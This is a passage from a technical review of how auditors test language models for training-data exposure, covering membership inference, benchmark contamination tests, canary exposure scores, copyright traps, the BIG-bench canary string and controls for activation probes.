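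Newer attacks detect more, but the objection still applies. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA clearly beats guessing on pre-trained language models, but LiRA requires reference models trained with and without the texts, which outsiders cannot produce for a large commercial system. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.85 on GitHub code from the Pile, where a blind baseline reached 0.79. At a low false positive rate, the attack found more than half of the members and the baseline found none, so the attack was probably using information from the model. On general web pages, Hacker News discussions and medical papers, its AUC was only 0.50 to 0.53.

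### The order of a benchmark's questions

An auditor checking whether a model was trained on a benchmark can sometimes avoid searching for controls. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions instead. If the publisher shuffled them at random, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this test, but it resembles their canary exception because the published order was chosen at random from a known set.

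A simple version of the test compares the probability of the file in its published order with its probability in 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable, the p-value is 1/100. Much smaller p-values would require an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. Without contamination, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether they do. If the differences average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 5/√50, or about 0.71. The average is then 2.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

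The test's power was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text mixed with benchmark files, most of which had about 1,000 questions. The test detected every file that occurred at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. It became reliable at around four copies, detected some files that occurred only twice, and missed all those that occurred once. These misses may matter little for benchmark scores, since a few repetitions barely changed scores in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, but larger models may learn more from a single copy.

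Oren and colleagues also tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions called ARC-Easy. But they ran 31 tests, and the chance of at least one result that low is about 3% even if none of the models is contaminated.

The test relies on the published order being arbitrary. A file sorted by topic or difficulty can produce a false positive, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a large exam benchmark, had this problem. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers and so should not assign a higher probability to the published order. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities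 for text the auditor chooses, which many providers of closed models don't return. The test can miss exposure to paraphrases, individually copied questions, reordered files and the documents the questions came from.

### Adding up weak signals

Maini and colleagues' method, dataset inference, combines the scores of many texts.

1. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used and comparable texts that nobody outside could have seen.
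2. A trusted third party, such as a court's expert, scores all of them with 52 membership inference methods.
3. On part of the texts, a linear model learns which scores best separate the published texts from the private ones.
4. A t-test on the remaining texts checks whether the published ones look more like members.

A score that is nearly useless for judging one text can become strong evidence when averaged over many. Suppose its AUC is 0.55 and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The group averages then differ by 0.18 standard deviations. The p-value would typically be about 0.1 with 100 texts in each group and about 0.00004 with 1,000 in each.

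Maini and colleagues tested dataset inference on the largest Pythia model. The method distinguished training data from held-back data in all 20 parts of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1 and often far lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When the researchers compared two sets of held-back texts, no p-value fell below 0.1.

However, those sets came from the same held-back data, so the comparison can't show what happens when an author's drafts are a poor match for the published texts. If the published texts are slightly more polished and this alone produces an AUC of 0.55, a test on 1,000 texts per group would again give a p-value of about 0.00004, even if the model had trained on none of them. Good matching therefore matters more for dataset inference than for tests on single texts. Dataset inference can also miss small collections, and it loses power if the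 private texts leaked too. A positive result doesn't identify which texts the developer used.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) measures a model's confidence in each benchmark item, first alone and then after a few other items from the same benchmark, so it needs no second set of texts. The added items usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar benchmark because they show its format and subject. If the model was trained on the benchmark, they add little and may disturb its recall of memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. This assumes that confidence falls because the model is familiar with the items themselves, but a model trained on very similar questions might react in the same way. A leak of only a few items would hardly change the score.

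### Freshly written twins

If a provider returns only answers, an auditor can still compare accuracy on a public benchmark with accuracy on a new one of the same kind. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 school maths problems written to match the public benchmark GSM8K in how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) summarises the results, in which some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's problems a higher probability tended to show larger drops.

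A drop of 8 points is too large to be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and if a model's true accuracy is 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. Drops of up to about 3 points could therefore be random.

The comparison assumes that the new problems are as hard as the originals, including in ways nobody measured. Even if they are, a drop in score may come from heavy training on problems in GSM8K's style rather than exposure to its test questions. A model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on the benchmark, because contamination may have almost no effect on the score. A twin benchmark, like a set of invented facts, loses its value once it is online.

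### Probes as membership tests

Some models have public parameters but undisclosed training data, so an auditor can also look in their activations for signs that they were trained on a given text. An earlier study trained a probe for this purpose and reported an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of a benchmark, it reached only 54.0% and 51.9%.

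In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Braun tries to separate familiarity from differences in the texts. Braun trains a probe to distinguish suspect questions from comparable unseen ones. The probe reads the activations at the end of each question, before the answer, because later activations would also reflect whether the model assigns the correct answer a high probability. Braun also runs a blind classifier, and the protocol gives no verdict if this classifier can tell the two groups apart. On WikiMIA, the blind classifier was right about 86% of the time.

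Braun then measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in style can also produce such changes, so he measures the same pattern between two groups of unseen questions and subtracts it. He obtains a p-value by shuffling the labels many times and refitting the probe each time.

He tested this on Oren and colleagues' contaminated models, which had trained on a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. The unused questions were ideal controls, and the blind classifier performed at about chance.

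| Copies in training | Text given to the probe | Original p-value | p-value including the correction's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 is doubtful as a detection because it comes from the model with fewer copies, where the signal should be weaker, and because the original calculation treated the correction as exact. When Braun re-estimated the correction with eight different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results in that test. Independent variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65 times the original. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, or a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's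 0.0745.

The order test had detected the set with 50 copies, with a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The model had therefore retained something about the file that Braun's probe did not find. The probe tests only for a linear signal that changes between layers in a particular way, and Braun leaves open whether models carry a general signal of familiarity.

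## Planting and reading canary strings

Most tests so far depend on control texts, which may differ from the suspect text in unnoticed ways. Auditors can avoid this problem by planting a canary drawn at random before training, because it differs only by chance from the strings they didn't draw. Marker canaries, the labels in benchmark files, are public and anyone can copy them, so a model's ability to recite one is harder to interpret.

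### The exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the exposure score in *The Secret Sharer*. An auditor computes it in four steps:

1. Choose a sentence with a blank, such as "The keeper's locker code is __", and a set R of strings that could fill it.
2. Draw one string at random and insert the completed sentence in the training data.
3. After training, compute the probability that the model gives the sentence with each string in R.
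4. Rank the strings from most to least probable and find the rank of the canary.

The score, in bits, is:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

|R| is the number of strings in the set. For a nine-digit code, |R| is one billion and log₂|R| is about 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure score | Chance of ranking this high if the model never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
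| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

A canary's maximum exposure score depends on how many candidates it is ranked against, so a four-digit code can't score more than 13.3. A high score doesn't mean that the model will output the canary. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the canary ranked first among a billion numbers, but the model's most probable first digit was wrong, so greedy extraction would have failed.

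### Why a random draw gives an exact false positive rate

If the model never trained on the canary, its ranking of the strings can't depend on which one the auditor drew. The model may prefer some numbers, such as those with repeated digits, but the auditor was no more likely to draw these than any others. The canary is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to |R|. To score at least e bits, it needs a rank of |R|/2ᵉ or better, so the probability is:

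P(score ≥ e) = (|R| / 2ᵉ) / |R| = 2⁻ᵉ

Ranks are whole numbers, so the exact probability can be slightly lower but never higher. An unseen canary therefore reaches 10 bits about once in 1,024 draws. This is why Zhang and colleagues exempt random canaries from their objection to membership inference.

The calculation works for any model and any scoring method, as long as the auditor draws the canary at random, doesn't replace it after seeing its score, and keeps it out of the test prompt. Passwords and dates that somebody chose don't count as random draws. Even when these conditions are met, about one in 1,000 unseen canaries will reach 10 bits by chance.

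Some ordinary documents already contain random strings, such as automatically generated order numbers. An auditor who knows how these strings were generated can treat them like planted canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach.

Scoring a billion strings takes a lot of compute, so auditors usually score a random sample. If the canary scores higher than all 999 sampled strings, its p-value is 1/1,000, as in the conformal test, but auditors can't tell from the sample whether its true score is 10 bits or 29.9. Carlini and colleagues therefore also fit a bell-shaped curve, possibly lopsided, to the sampled scores and extrapolate. The curve passed a statistical check on a million samples, but this is little evidence that it fits far beyond them. An extrapolated score of 40 bits is evidence of strong memorisation, but it doesn't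 establish a false positive rate of 2⁻⁴⁰.

### The Secret Sharer experiments

Carlini and colleagues began with a tiny model of about 600,000 parameters. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained the model on it all repeatedly. When they supplied the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest.

They then planted canaries in several kinds of model. A translation model fully memorised a canary inserted four times among 100,000 sentence pairs. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests words as people write emails, was trained on over a billion word sequences. Even 10,000 insertions in that data gave a score of only about 10 bits, and very rare canaries showed no measurable memorisation. The number of insertions alone therefore doesn't predict the score. Training settings also matter, because some models that predicted text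 about equally well had very different scores for the same canary.

In one experiment, the memorisation score peaked when the model was best at predicting new text, so memorisation was not a sign that training had gone on for too long. Common methods for preventing overtraining didn't reduce memorisation, but differential privacy did. This training method limits how much any one text can change the model, partly by adding random noise. It reduced a score of 31 bits to between about 1 and 4.

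To check whether the score predicts extraction in practice, Carlini and colleagues tried to extract canaries from sets of about 2³⁰ strings. Their search algorithm always succeeded when the extrapolated score was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. They also tested ten real credit card and social security numbers in the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and could extract three. The exact false positive rate doesn't apply to such secrets, because card numbers follow rules that a model may learn from other cards.

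All these models are far smaller than current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how many insertions a modern model needs. The method doesn't depend on a model's size.

### Reading the scores of many canaries

Jagielski (2023) explains what exposure scores to expect by chance in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*. If a model has memorised nothing, the average score is about 1.44 bits, the median is 1, and a quarter of the canaries score 2 or more. An average of 1.5 bits is therefore no sign of memorisation, even though it is above zero. Jagielski prefers the median because a few very high scores can distort the average.

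The median score also gives the error rates of a membership test. If the median is 5 bits, a test that flags every string scoring at least 5 bits finds half of the canaries, so its power is 50%. It also flags about 3% (2⁻⁵) of unseen strings.

For models trained with differential privacy, the same numbers test the developer's promise. Differential privacy has a parameter, ε, and guarantees that the power of any membership test is at most e^ε times its false positive rate. It follows that:

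ε ≥ ln 2 × (median score − 1)

A median of 5 bits gives ε ≥ 2.8. If the developer claims that ε is 1, either the claim is wrong or the training didn't work as intended. Jagielski adds two corrections. If each canary occurs four times in the data, the auditor must divide the bound by four, which lowers it to 0.7 and makes it consistent with the developer's claim. The auditor must also allow for sampling error, since the median comes from a limited number of canaries and comparison strings.

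Jagielski also recommends calibration, which adjusts each score for how predictable the string is anyway, much like the reference-model score in membership inference. Calibration can raise the scores of memorised canaries considerably. The false positive rate stays exact as long as the auditor treats every string in the set the same way.

### Canaries that are easier to detect

Auditors can also choose canaries that are easier to detect or reconstruct. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several types on a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Membership inference worked best on canaries generated at a high temperature, a setting that makes a language model choose improbable words more often, while canaries generated at a moderate temperature were the easiest to reconstruct. The best choice therefore depends on whether the auditor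 wants to detect training exposure or measure how much text someone could extract.

A language model doesn't generate all strings with equal probability, so the formula for a uniform draw no longer applies directly. The auditor can instead generate the comparison strings with the same model and settings as the canary. An unseen canary is then equally likely to have any rank among them.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Panda and colleagues studied two other choices in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025). One was what kind of text to put before the secret, and the other was whether to train the model only on the secret or also on the text around it.

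Strong canaries make a test more likely to detect memorisation, but they show how much a model memorises in an unfavourable case. Carlini and colleagues recommend highly unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more ordinary ones for estimating the average. A developer whose model memorised strings of random words can't assume that the model memorised ordinary customer emails to the same degree.

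### Context, repetition, timing and interference

*Unmasking the Secret Code*, which OpenAI researchers published in October 2026, shows how much a score can depend on details that audits often leave out. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and desired responses. Each canary added a four-digit code to the response. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others the researchers blacked out the code in the input. The prompts used to measure memorisation never contained the code.

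The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was then trained to sort questions from bank customers. The maximum score is 13.3 bits.

| Code in the training input | Appearances of each canary | Other conditions | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 64 | | Below 1.2 |
| Hidden | 16 | | 13.3 |
| Hidden | 4 | All canaries appear 4 times | 3.4 |
| Hidden | 4 | Other canaries appear more or less often | 13.3 |
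| Hidden | 8 | First fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.7 |
| Hidden | 8 | Last fifth of training, constant learning rate | 13.3 |
| Hidden | 8 | First fifth of training, falling learning rate | 8.8 |
| Hidden | 8 | Last fifth of training, falling learning rate | 1.3 |

Context had the largest effect. A model can copy a code that appears in its input, so it has little need to associate the code with the customer. When the input contained a different code, the model copied the new one every time. If an auditor left the original code in the prompt, a model that had memorised almost nothing would still recite it perfectly. When the input contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary digits, the scores were mostly in between.

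The effect of a canary's timing depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. At a constant rate, canaries that appear late score higher because the model has less training left in which to forget them. But developers often reduce the rate towards the end of training, so late canaries change the parameters very little. In a model that processes screenshots, canaries that appeared twice scored higher when the appearances were 125 training steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart.

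Canaries also affect one another. In the same screenshot model, the researchers kept one group of canaries unchanged and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. The median score of canaries that appeared only once rose from 4.1 to 7.0 bits. The cause is unclear, but an audit that plants many canaries may overstate how well the model would remember a single secret.

These experiments cover only fine-tuning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to real private records. The effects change the power of a canary test but not its false positive rate. A score of 13 bits is therefore strong evidence whatever the order of the training data, but a score of 1 may only mean that the canary appeared at an unfavourable point in training.

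Whether a canary counts as memorised can also depend on the test. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which tests gave conflicting results on whether a model had memorised planted strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the exposure score and whether the model outputs the canary.

### Copyright traps and data watermarks

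Writers and publishers can use the same method without the developer's cooperation. A copyright trap is a canary hidden in a published work where readers won't notice it but a web crawler will copy it. Suppose the publisher of the Marrowick pamphlet hides a string of six words on its web page, drawing each word at random from a list of 1,024, which gives 2⁶⁰ possible strings. If a later model gives the trap a higher probability than each of 9,999 other strings drawn in the same way, the p-value is 1 in 10,000.

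These probabilities aren't available for many closed models, but the publisher can still give the model the first three words and ask for the other three. If the trap wasn't in the training data, each attempt has at most a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of being right, so the chance that any of 1,000 attempts is right is less than one in a million.

A trap also helps identify the source. Reviews and travel blogs may quote the pamphlet but are unlikely to quote hidden text. A positive result therefore points to the web page or a complete copy of it, including a pirated one.

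The main difficulty is that the test may miss a string the model was trained on. The Smart Compose results suggest that a small model trained on a huge corpus retains almost nothing of a rare string, although larger models may retain more. Repeating the string should help, but developers often remove duplicates and may delete text that looks meaningless. Repeating it within one document may also be less effective than it seems, because the model can copy later occurrences from earlier ones. This copying would resemble what happened with the visible codes in the OpenAI study, but the study didn't test repetition within a document.

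A publisher can also plant many different traps. If the model saw none of them, each has an independent 50% chance of ranking in the upper half of its set. The chance that at least 15 out of 20 do so is about 2%, so the publisher can detect training exposure even if no single trap gives a convincing score.

Data watermarks spread the signal through the visible text. The publisher could write two equally good versions of 30 sentences in the pamphlet and toss a coin to decide which version of each to print. A model that wasn't trained on the pamphlet should give the printed version a higher probability for about 15 sentences. If the tested model does so for 22, the p-value is about 0.8%. A general bias toward some wordings doesn't affect the test, because each version was equally likely to be printed. The publisher must keep the unused versions private and needs the model's probabilities for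 both versions.

A secret-key watermark, which slightly favours some words over others, uses the same principle. If the model's output contains more words favoured by the real key than by any of 999 random, unused keys, the p-value is 1/1,000. Paraphrasing weakens both kinds of watermark because it replaces the chosen words.

### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known marker canary is in BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of test tasks for language models. All the task files contain the same long hexadecimal string, and developers are asked to exclude any document containing it from their training data. This only works if developers know about the string and choose to filter out those documents.

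Several models can recite the string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short post relaying someone else's findings, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training. A tester later got the correct string from Llama 3.1 405B with three prompts. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output it, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude Opus 4.5. These are informal tests by individuals, and comparable reports on newer models are hard to find.

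Nobody could guess such a string. If 32 hexadecimal digits are random, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. But two explanations don't involve training at all:

- **Web search.** The tester of Llama 3.1 first used Meta's own website, where the model looked the string up online, and had to switch to another service.
- **The prompt.** The string may occur in an earlier message, an attached document or hidden instructions from the provider. A new conversation rules out only the first two.

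Once the auditor has excluded both, a correct recital proves that the string was in the training data. It doesn't prove that the BIG-bench questions were there, because the string also occurs elsewhere. Blog posts about AI evaluation quote it, and many later benchmarks include it in their own canaries so that existing filters will catch them. Copies may also come from published conversations in which other models recite the string.

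*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from the recital that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Given how Google filters its data, the model could also have learned the string from pages that contain no benchmark questions. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr, who works on AI products at Google, confirmed that the company doesn't filter out canary strings and uses other methods to exclude benchmarks. In the comments on that post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini, apparently Orr, explains that Google removes texts that contain benchmark questions, whether or not they include a canary. A blog post that quotes only the string would pass this filter. The commenter considers it stronger than filtering by canary but would prefer to use both. The post disagrees, arguing that Google's method misses benchmarks nobody thought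 to exclude, as well as discussions of individual questions. Neither the post nor the commenter gives any measurements.

Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly recites the BIG-bench canary, even though Anthropic states in its report on the model that it dropped documents containing the string. The filter may have missed copies with unusual formatting, but this is speculation.

The same report shows that questions can also end up in training data without a canary. Anthropic found rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, in the training data, along with official solutions and answers generated by models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned incorrectly and reached a fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. It then gave their sum as 237, the correct answer to the question, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. An auditor therefore has to test separately for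 whether a model can recite a canary and whether it has seen the questions.

An auditor can check whether a model saw the questions by testing whether it memorised the task files. According to jmason.ie, GPT-4-base recalled large parts of the code for 4 of 19 BIG-bench tasks. This is more direct evidence than the canary, but the post mentions no matched controls, and some of the code may also have been available elsewhere. Even memorised questions don't prove that the benchmark score is too high, because contamination may barely affect it, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment.

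Benchmark designers could make future recitals of the shared marker more informative by planting a different random canary beside it in each file and never quoting those canaries elsewhere. Developers could still filter by the marker. If a model recited the marker but gave the canaries only chance-level scores, it might have learned the marker from blog posts. High scores for the canaries in particular files would show that the model had trained on those files or copies of them.

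## Training a probe and ruling out other sources of its accuracy

Recall tests, memorisation tests and canaries rely on a model's output, while a probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't express. But a probe also learns from its training examples, and it may predict the labels from the wording of the statements or from patterns in the labels. High accuracy is evidence about the model only once the auditor has ruled out these other sources.

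### Training a probe in four steps

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model's activations distinguish true from false statements about who designed which lighthouse.

The auditor first writes statements such as "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse" and labels each one true or false. If the true statements come from an encyclopedia and the auditor makes up the false ones, the two groups may differ in style, and a probe can score well by recognising the style. The auditor can avoid this by creating the false statements from the true ones, swapping the architects' names, as long as each name appears equally often under both labels. The labels can also be wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes an answer key that gave the muon's half-life as 2.197 microseconds, which is its mean lifetime. The half-life is about 1.52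 microseconds.

Next, the auditor runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer for one token, usually the last. The layer is harder to choose, so many researchers train a probe on every layer and report the highest accuracy, which inflates the result. Suppose none of 29 layers carries any information about truth, and the auditor tests each probe on 150 statements. The accuracies then scatter around 50% with a standard error of about 4 points. If they were independent, the best of the 29 would average about 58%.

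Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Kazei estimated it by shuffling the labels and repeating the search for the best layer. The best probe appeared to beat a text-only classifier by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of the shuffles. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on a separate set of statements and running the final test only once.

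The third step is to fit the probe. A common type, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a statement is true as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. There are often more activations per statement than there are statements. For example, Kazei had 784 questions with 2,048 activations each. A linear classifier can then fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Regularisation reduces this risk by penalising large weights. Kazei also compressed the 2,048 numbers into the 16 combinations that varied most. The auditor must compute any such compression from the training statements alone, or information about the test statements will leak into the probe.

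Finally, the auditor tests the probe on statements held back from training. When there are few statements, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. Either way, the accuracy means little if the test statements are too closely related to the training statements.

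### How a probe can learn a fact from its own labels

Suppose the probe's training statements include "Edda Quillan designed the Marrowick lighthouse", labelled true, and its test statements include "The architect of the Marrowick lighthouse was Edda Quillan". The model's activations reflect both names even if neither appeared in the model's training data. The probe can learn from the auditor's label that this pair of names goes with "true" and then classify the test statement correctly, which would lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model knew who designed the lighthouse.

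A single name can have the same effect. If most training statements about Quillan are true, the probe may learn to classify any statement about her as true. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a grammatical example. A probe that learns from its labels that "walk" is a verb can label the word correctly when it occurs again, even if the activations contain no general information about verbs.

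The auditor can prevent this by splitting the data by entity, so that the statements about a given lighthouse or architect are all in the training set or all in the test set. The auditor then has to leave out statements that pair a training architect with a test lighthouse. Splitting by topic is not always enough. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on other topics and tested them on statements about capitals, accuracy reached 97%. One of the training topics was cities, and they attribute part of this score to the overlap.

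Related statements also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the test has 200 statements, ten about each of 20 lighthouses, and the probe scores 62%. If the statements were independent, the standard error at chance would be 3.5 percentage points, and 62% would be 3.4 standard errors above 50%. But if a probe that is right about one statement tends to be right about the others on the same lighthouse, with a correlation of 0.5, the 200 statements are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The standard error is then 8.3 points, and 62% is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. The auditor should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the number of lighthouses.

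### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn from its labels. They studied probes that sort words into 45 grammatical categories using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "lighthouse" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these categories, so a probe must recognise each word and memorise its label to predict them.

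Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network does nearly as well on random categories, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang made networks more selective by using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or stronger penalties on large weights. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't reliably help. The linear probe's 71.2% on random categories shows that even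 a simple probe can memorise a great deal. But the probe may solve the two tasks in different ways, so we can't conclude that 71.2 points of its accuracy on the real task came from memorisation.

The measure has two known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up can solve the control task without any learned parameters. The look-up gives each word the label it had in the training set, and gives new words the most common label. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 15% of them, the look-up scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. The control task therefore measures one skill, recognising words, and doesn't resemble a real linguistic task.

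The other weakness is that accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one that had random parameters, presumably because the trained model's activations made individual words easier to recognise. An auditor comparing two models therefore can't assume that the one with the more selective result has more knowledge.

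In a control task for facts, the random labels must belong to something that occurs in both the training and the test set, such as an architect's name. Suppose the auditor gives each architect a random label, and the probe scores 82% on these labels and 90% on the real ones. The selectivity is only 8 points, which suggests that the probe could be relying on names. If the auditor instead gave each statement its own random label, the probe would score about 50% on new statements, and the selectivity of 40 points would hide the problem. If the auditor has split the data by entity, the control accuracy is about 50% even with one label per architect, because the probe has never seen the test architects' labels. Selectivity then adds no information beyond the accuracy on the real labels.

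A probe can have high selectivity without detecting whether statements are true. If true statements about lighthouses are longer than false ones, a probe that detects length will do well on the real task and badly on the control task, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for facts.

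### Probing an untrained model

Another control is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random parameters. This copy has learned no facts, but its activations still depend on the words in the statement. If a probe scores 65% on the untrained copy and 70% on the trained model, most of the probe's accuracy doesn't require anything the model learned. Zhong and colleagues used the same control for tuned prompts.

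*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why a linear probe can work on an untrained network. A network turns its input into a long list of numbers, each combining parts of the input in a different way. If the list is long enough, some weighted sum of these numbers will approximate almost any smooth property of the input, even if the network's parameters are random.

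In one simulation, two hidden numbers determined the input to a network. Once the network had about 100 activations, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. The probe's accuracy therefore couldn't show whether a network had learned to represent the numbers.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the variation in the activations the hidden numbers explain. In networks with 1,024 activations, the hidden numbers explained 99% of the variation when the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% when it was trained without one, and about 20% when it was random. The second test checks whether the directions in which the activations vary most correspond to the hidden numbers, and the third checks whether the probe still works under new conditions. The researchers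 also applied the tests to six image-processing models. These models had more structure than a random network, but much less than they would have had if the probed properties had dominated the activations.

These experiments used vision models, and the results apply only partly to facts. The hidden numbers determined the input, so a network could compute them from it. But a sentence that names a possible designer of the Marrowick lighthouse doesn't show whether that person designed it. A probe on an untrained language model may therefore detect years, topics or the word "not", but it can't detect an arbitrary fact if the data are properly split by entity. The reverse test is also less useful for facts, because activations have to represent wording, grammar and subject as well. Truth may explain little of their variation even in a model that represents it clearly.

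To show that a model knows a fact, a probe must be more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained copy, but this is not enough. Training can also make the model better at representing cues in the text, such as how formal a sentence sounds, which would raise the probe's accuracy even if the model didn't know the facts.

### Classifiers that see only the text

An auditor can measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels by training a classifier on the same labels without access to the activations. Kazei did this in a single-author preprint from November 2026, using ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions. The probe used the activations just before the model began its answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. This tests whether the activations indicate that the model knows an answer, but it does not identify the answer.

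Many such studies combine easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about events after it. A model gets most of the first group right and most of the second group wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions a recent year. Kazei added 153 obscure questions, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, that the model was likely to get wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly answered 62.2% of the easy questions, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after the cutoff.

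Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers that had no access to the activations. One used the words and word pairs in the question, and another used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question-setter's estimate of the question's difficulty. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Questions | Always guessing the more common outcome | Best of the four classifiers | Probe | Probe's advantage over the best classifier |
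|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
| The 296 from before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 points |
| The 153 obscure ones | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

On the questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats guessing by 32 points, but almost all of that advantage disappears when it is compared with the best classifier. The remaining differences are smaller than the typical variation between the five cross-validation folds, which was 3 to 6 points. For this model, the probe may have detected little more than how difficult a question looks.

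The size of the advantage depends on some of Kazei's choices. The estimate of difficulty isn't part of the question's text, and without it the advantage on all questions is 4.5 points. Qwen3-1.7B itself graded the answers, and a stricter grader, Google's Gemini with web search, agreed with 87% of the grades. With Gemini's grades, the probe's advantage over the word-based classifier rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points. A later automated check flagged problems with dozens of the answers and found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, which Kazei had not kept on the same side of the split.

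The result doesn't hold for all models. Kazei also tested Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and used two older question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, with samples in which half the answers were correct. On PopQA, the probe's advantage was 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, it was 21.3 and 9.6. For a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the advantage on PopQA was only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama refuses many questions, and these refusals count as not correct, but leaving them out only reduced the probe's advantage to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

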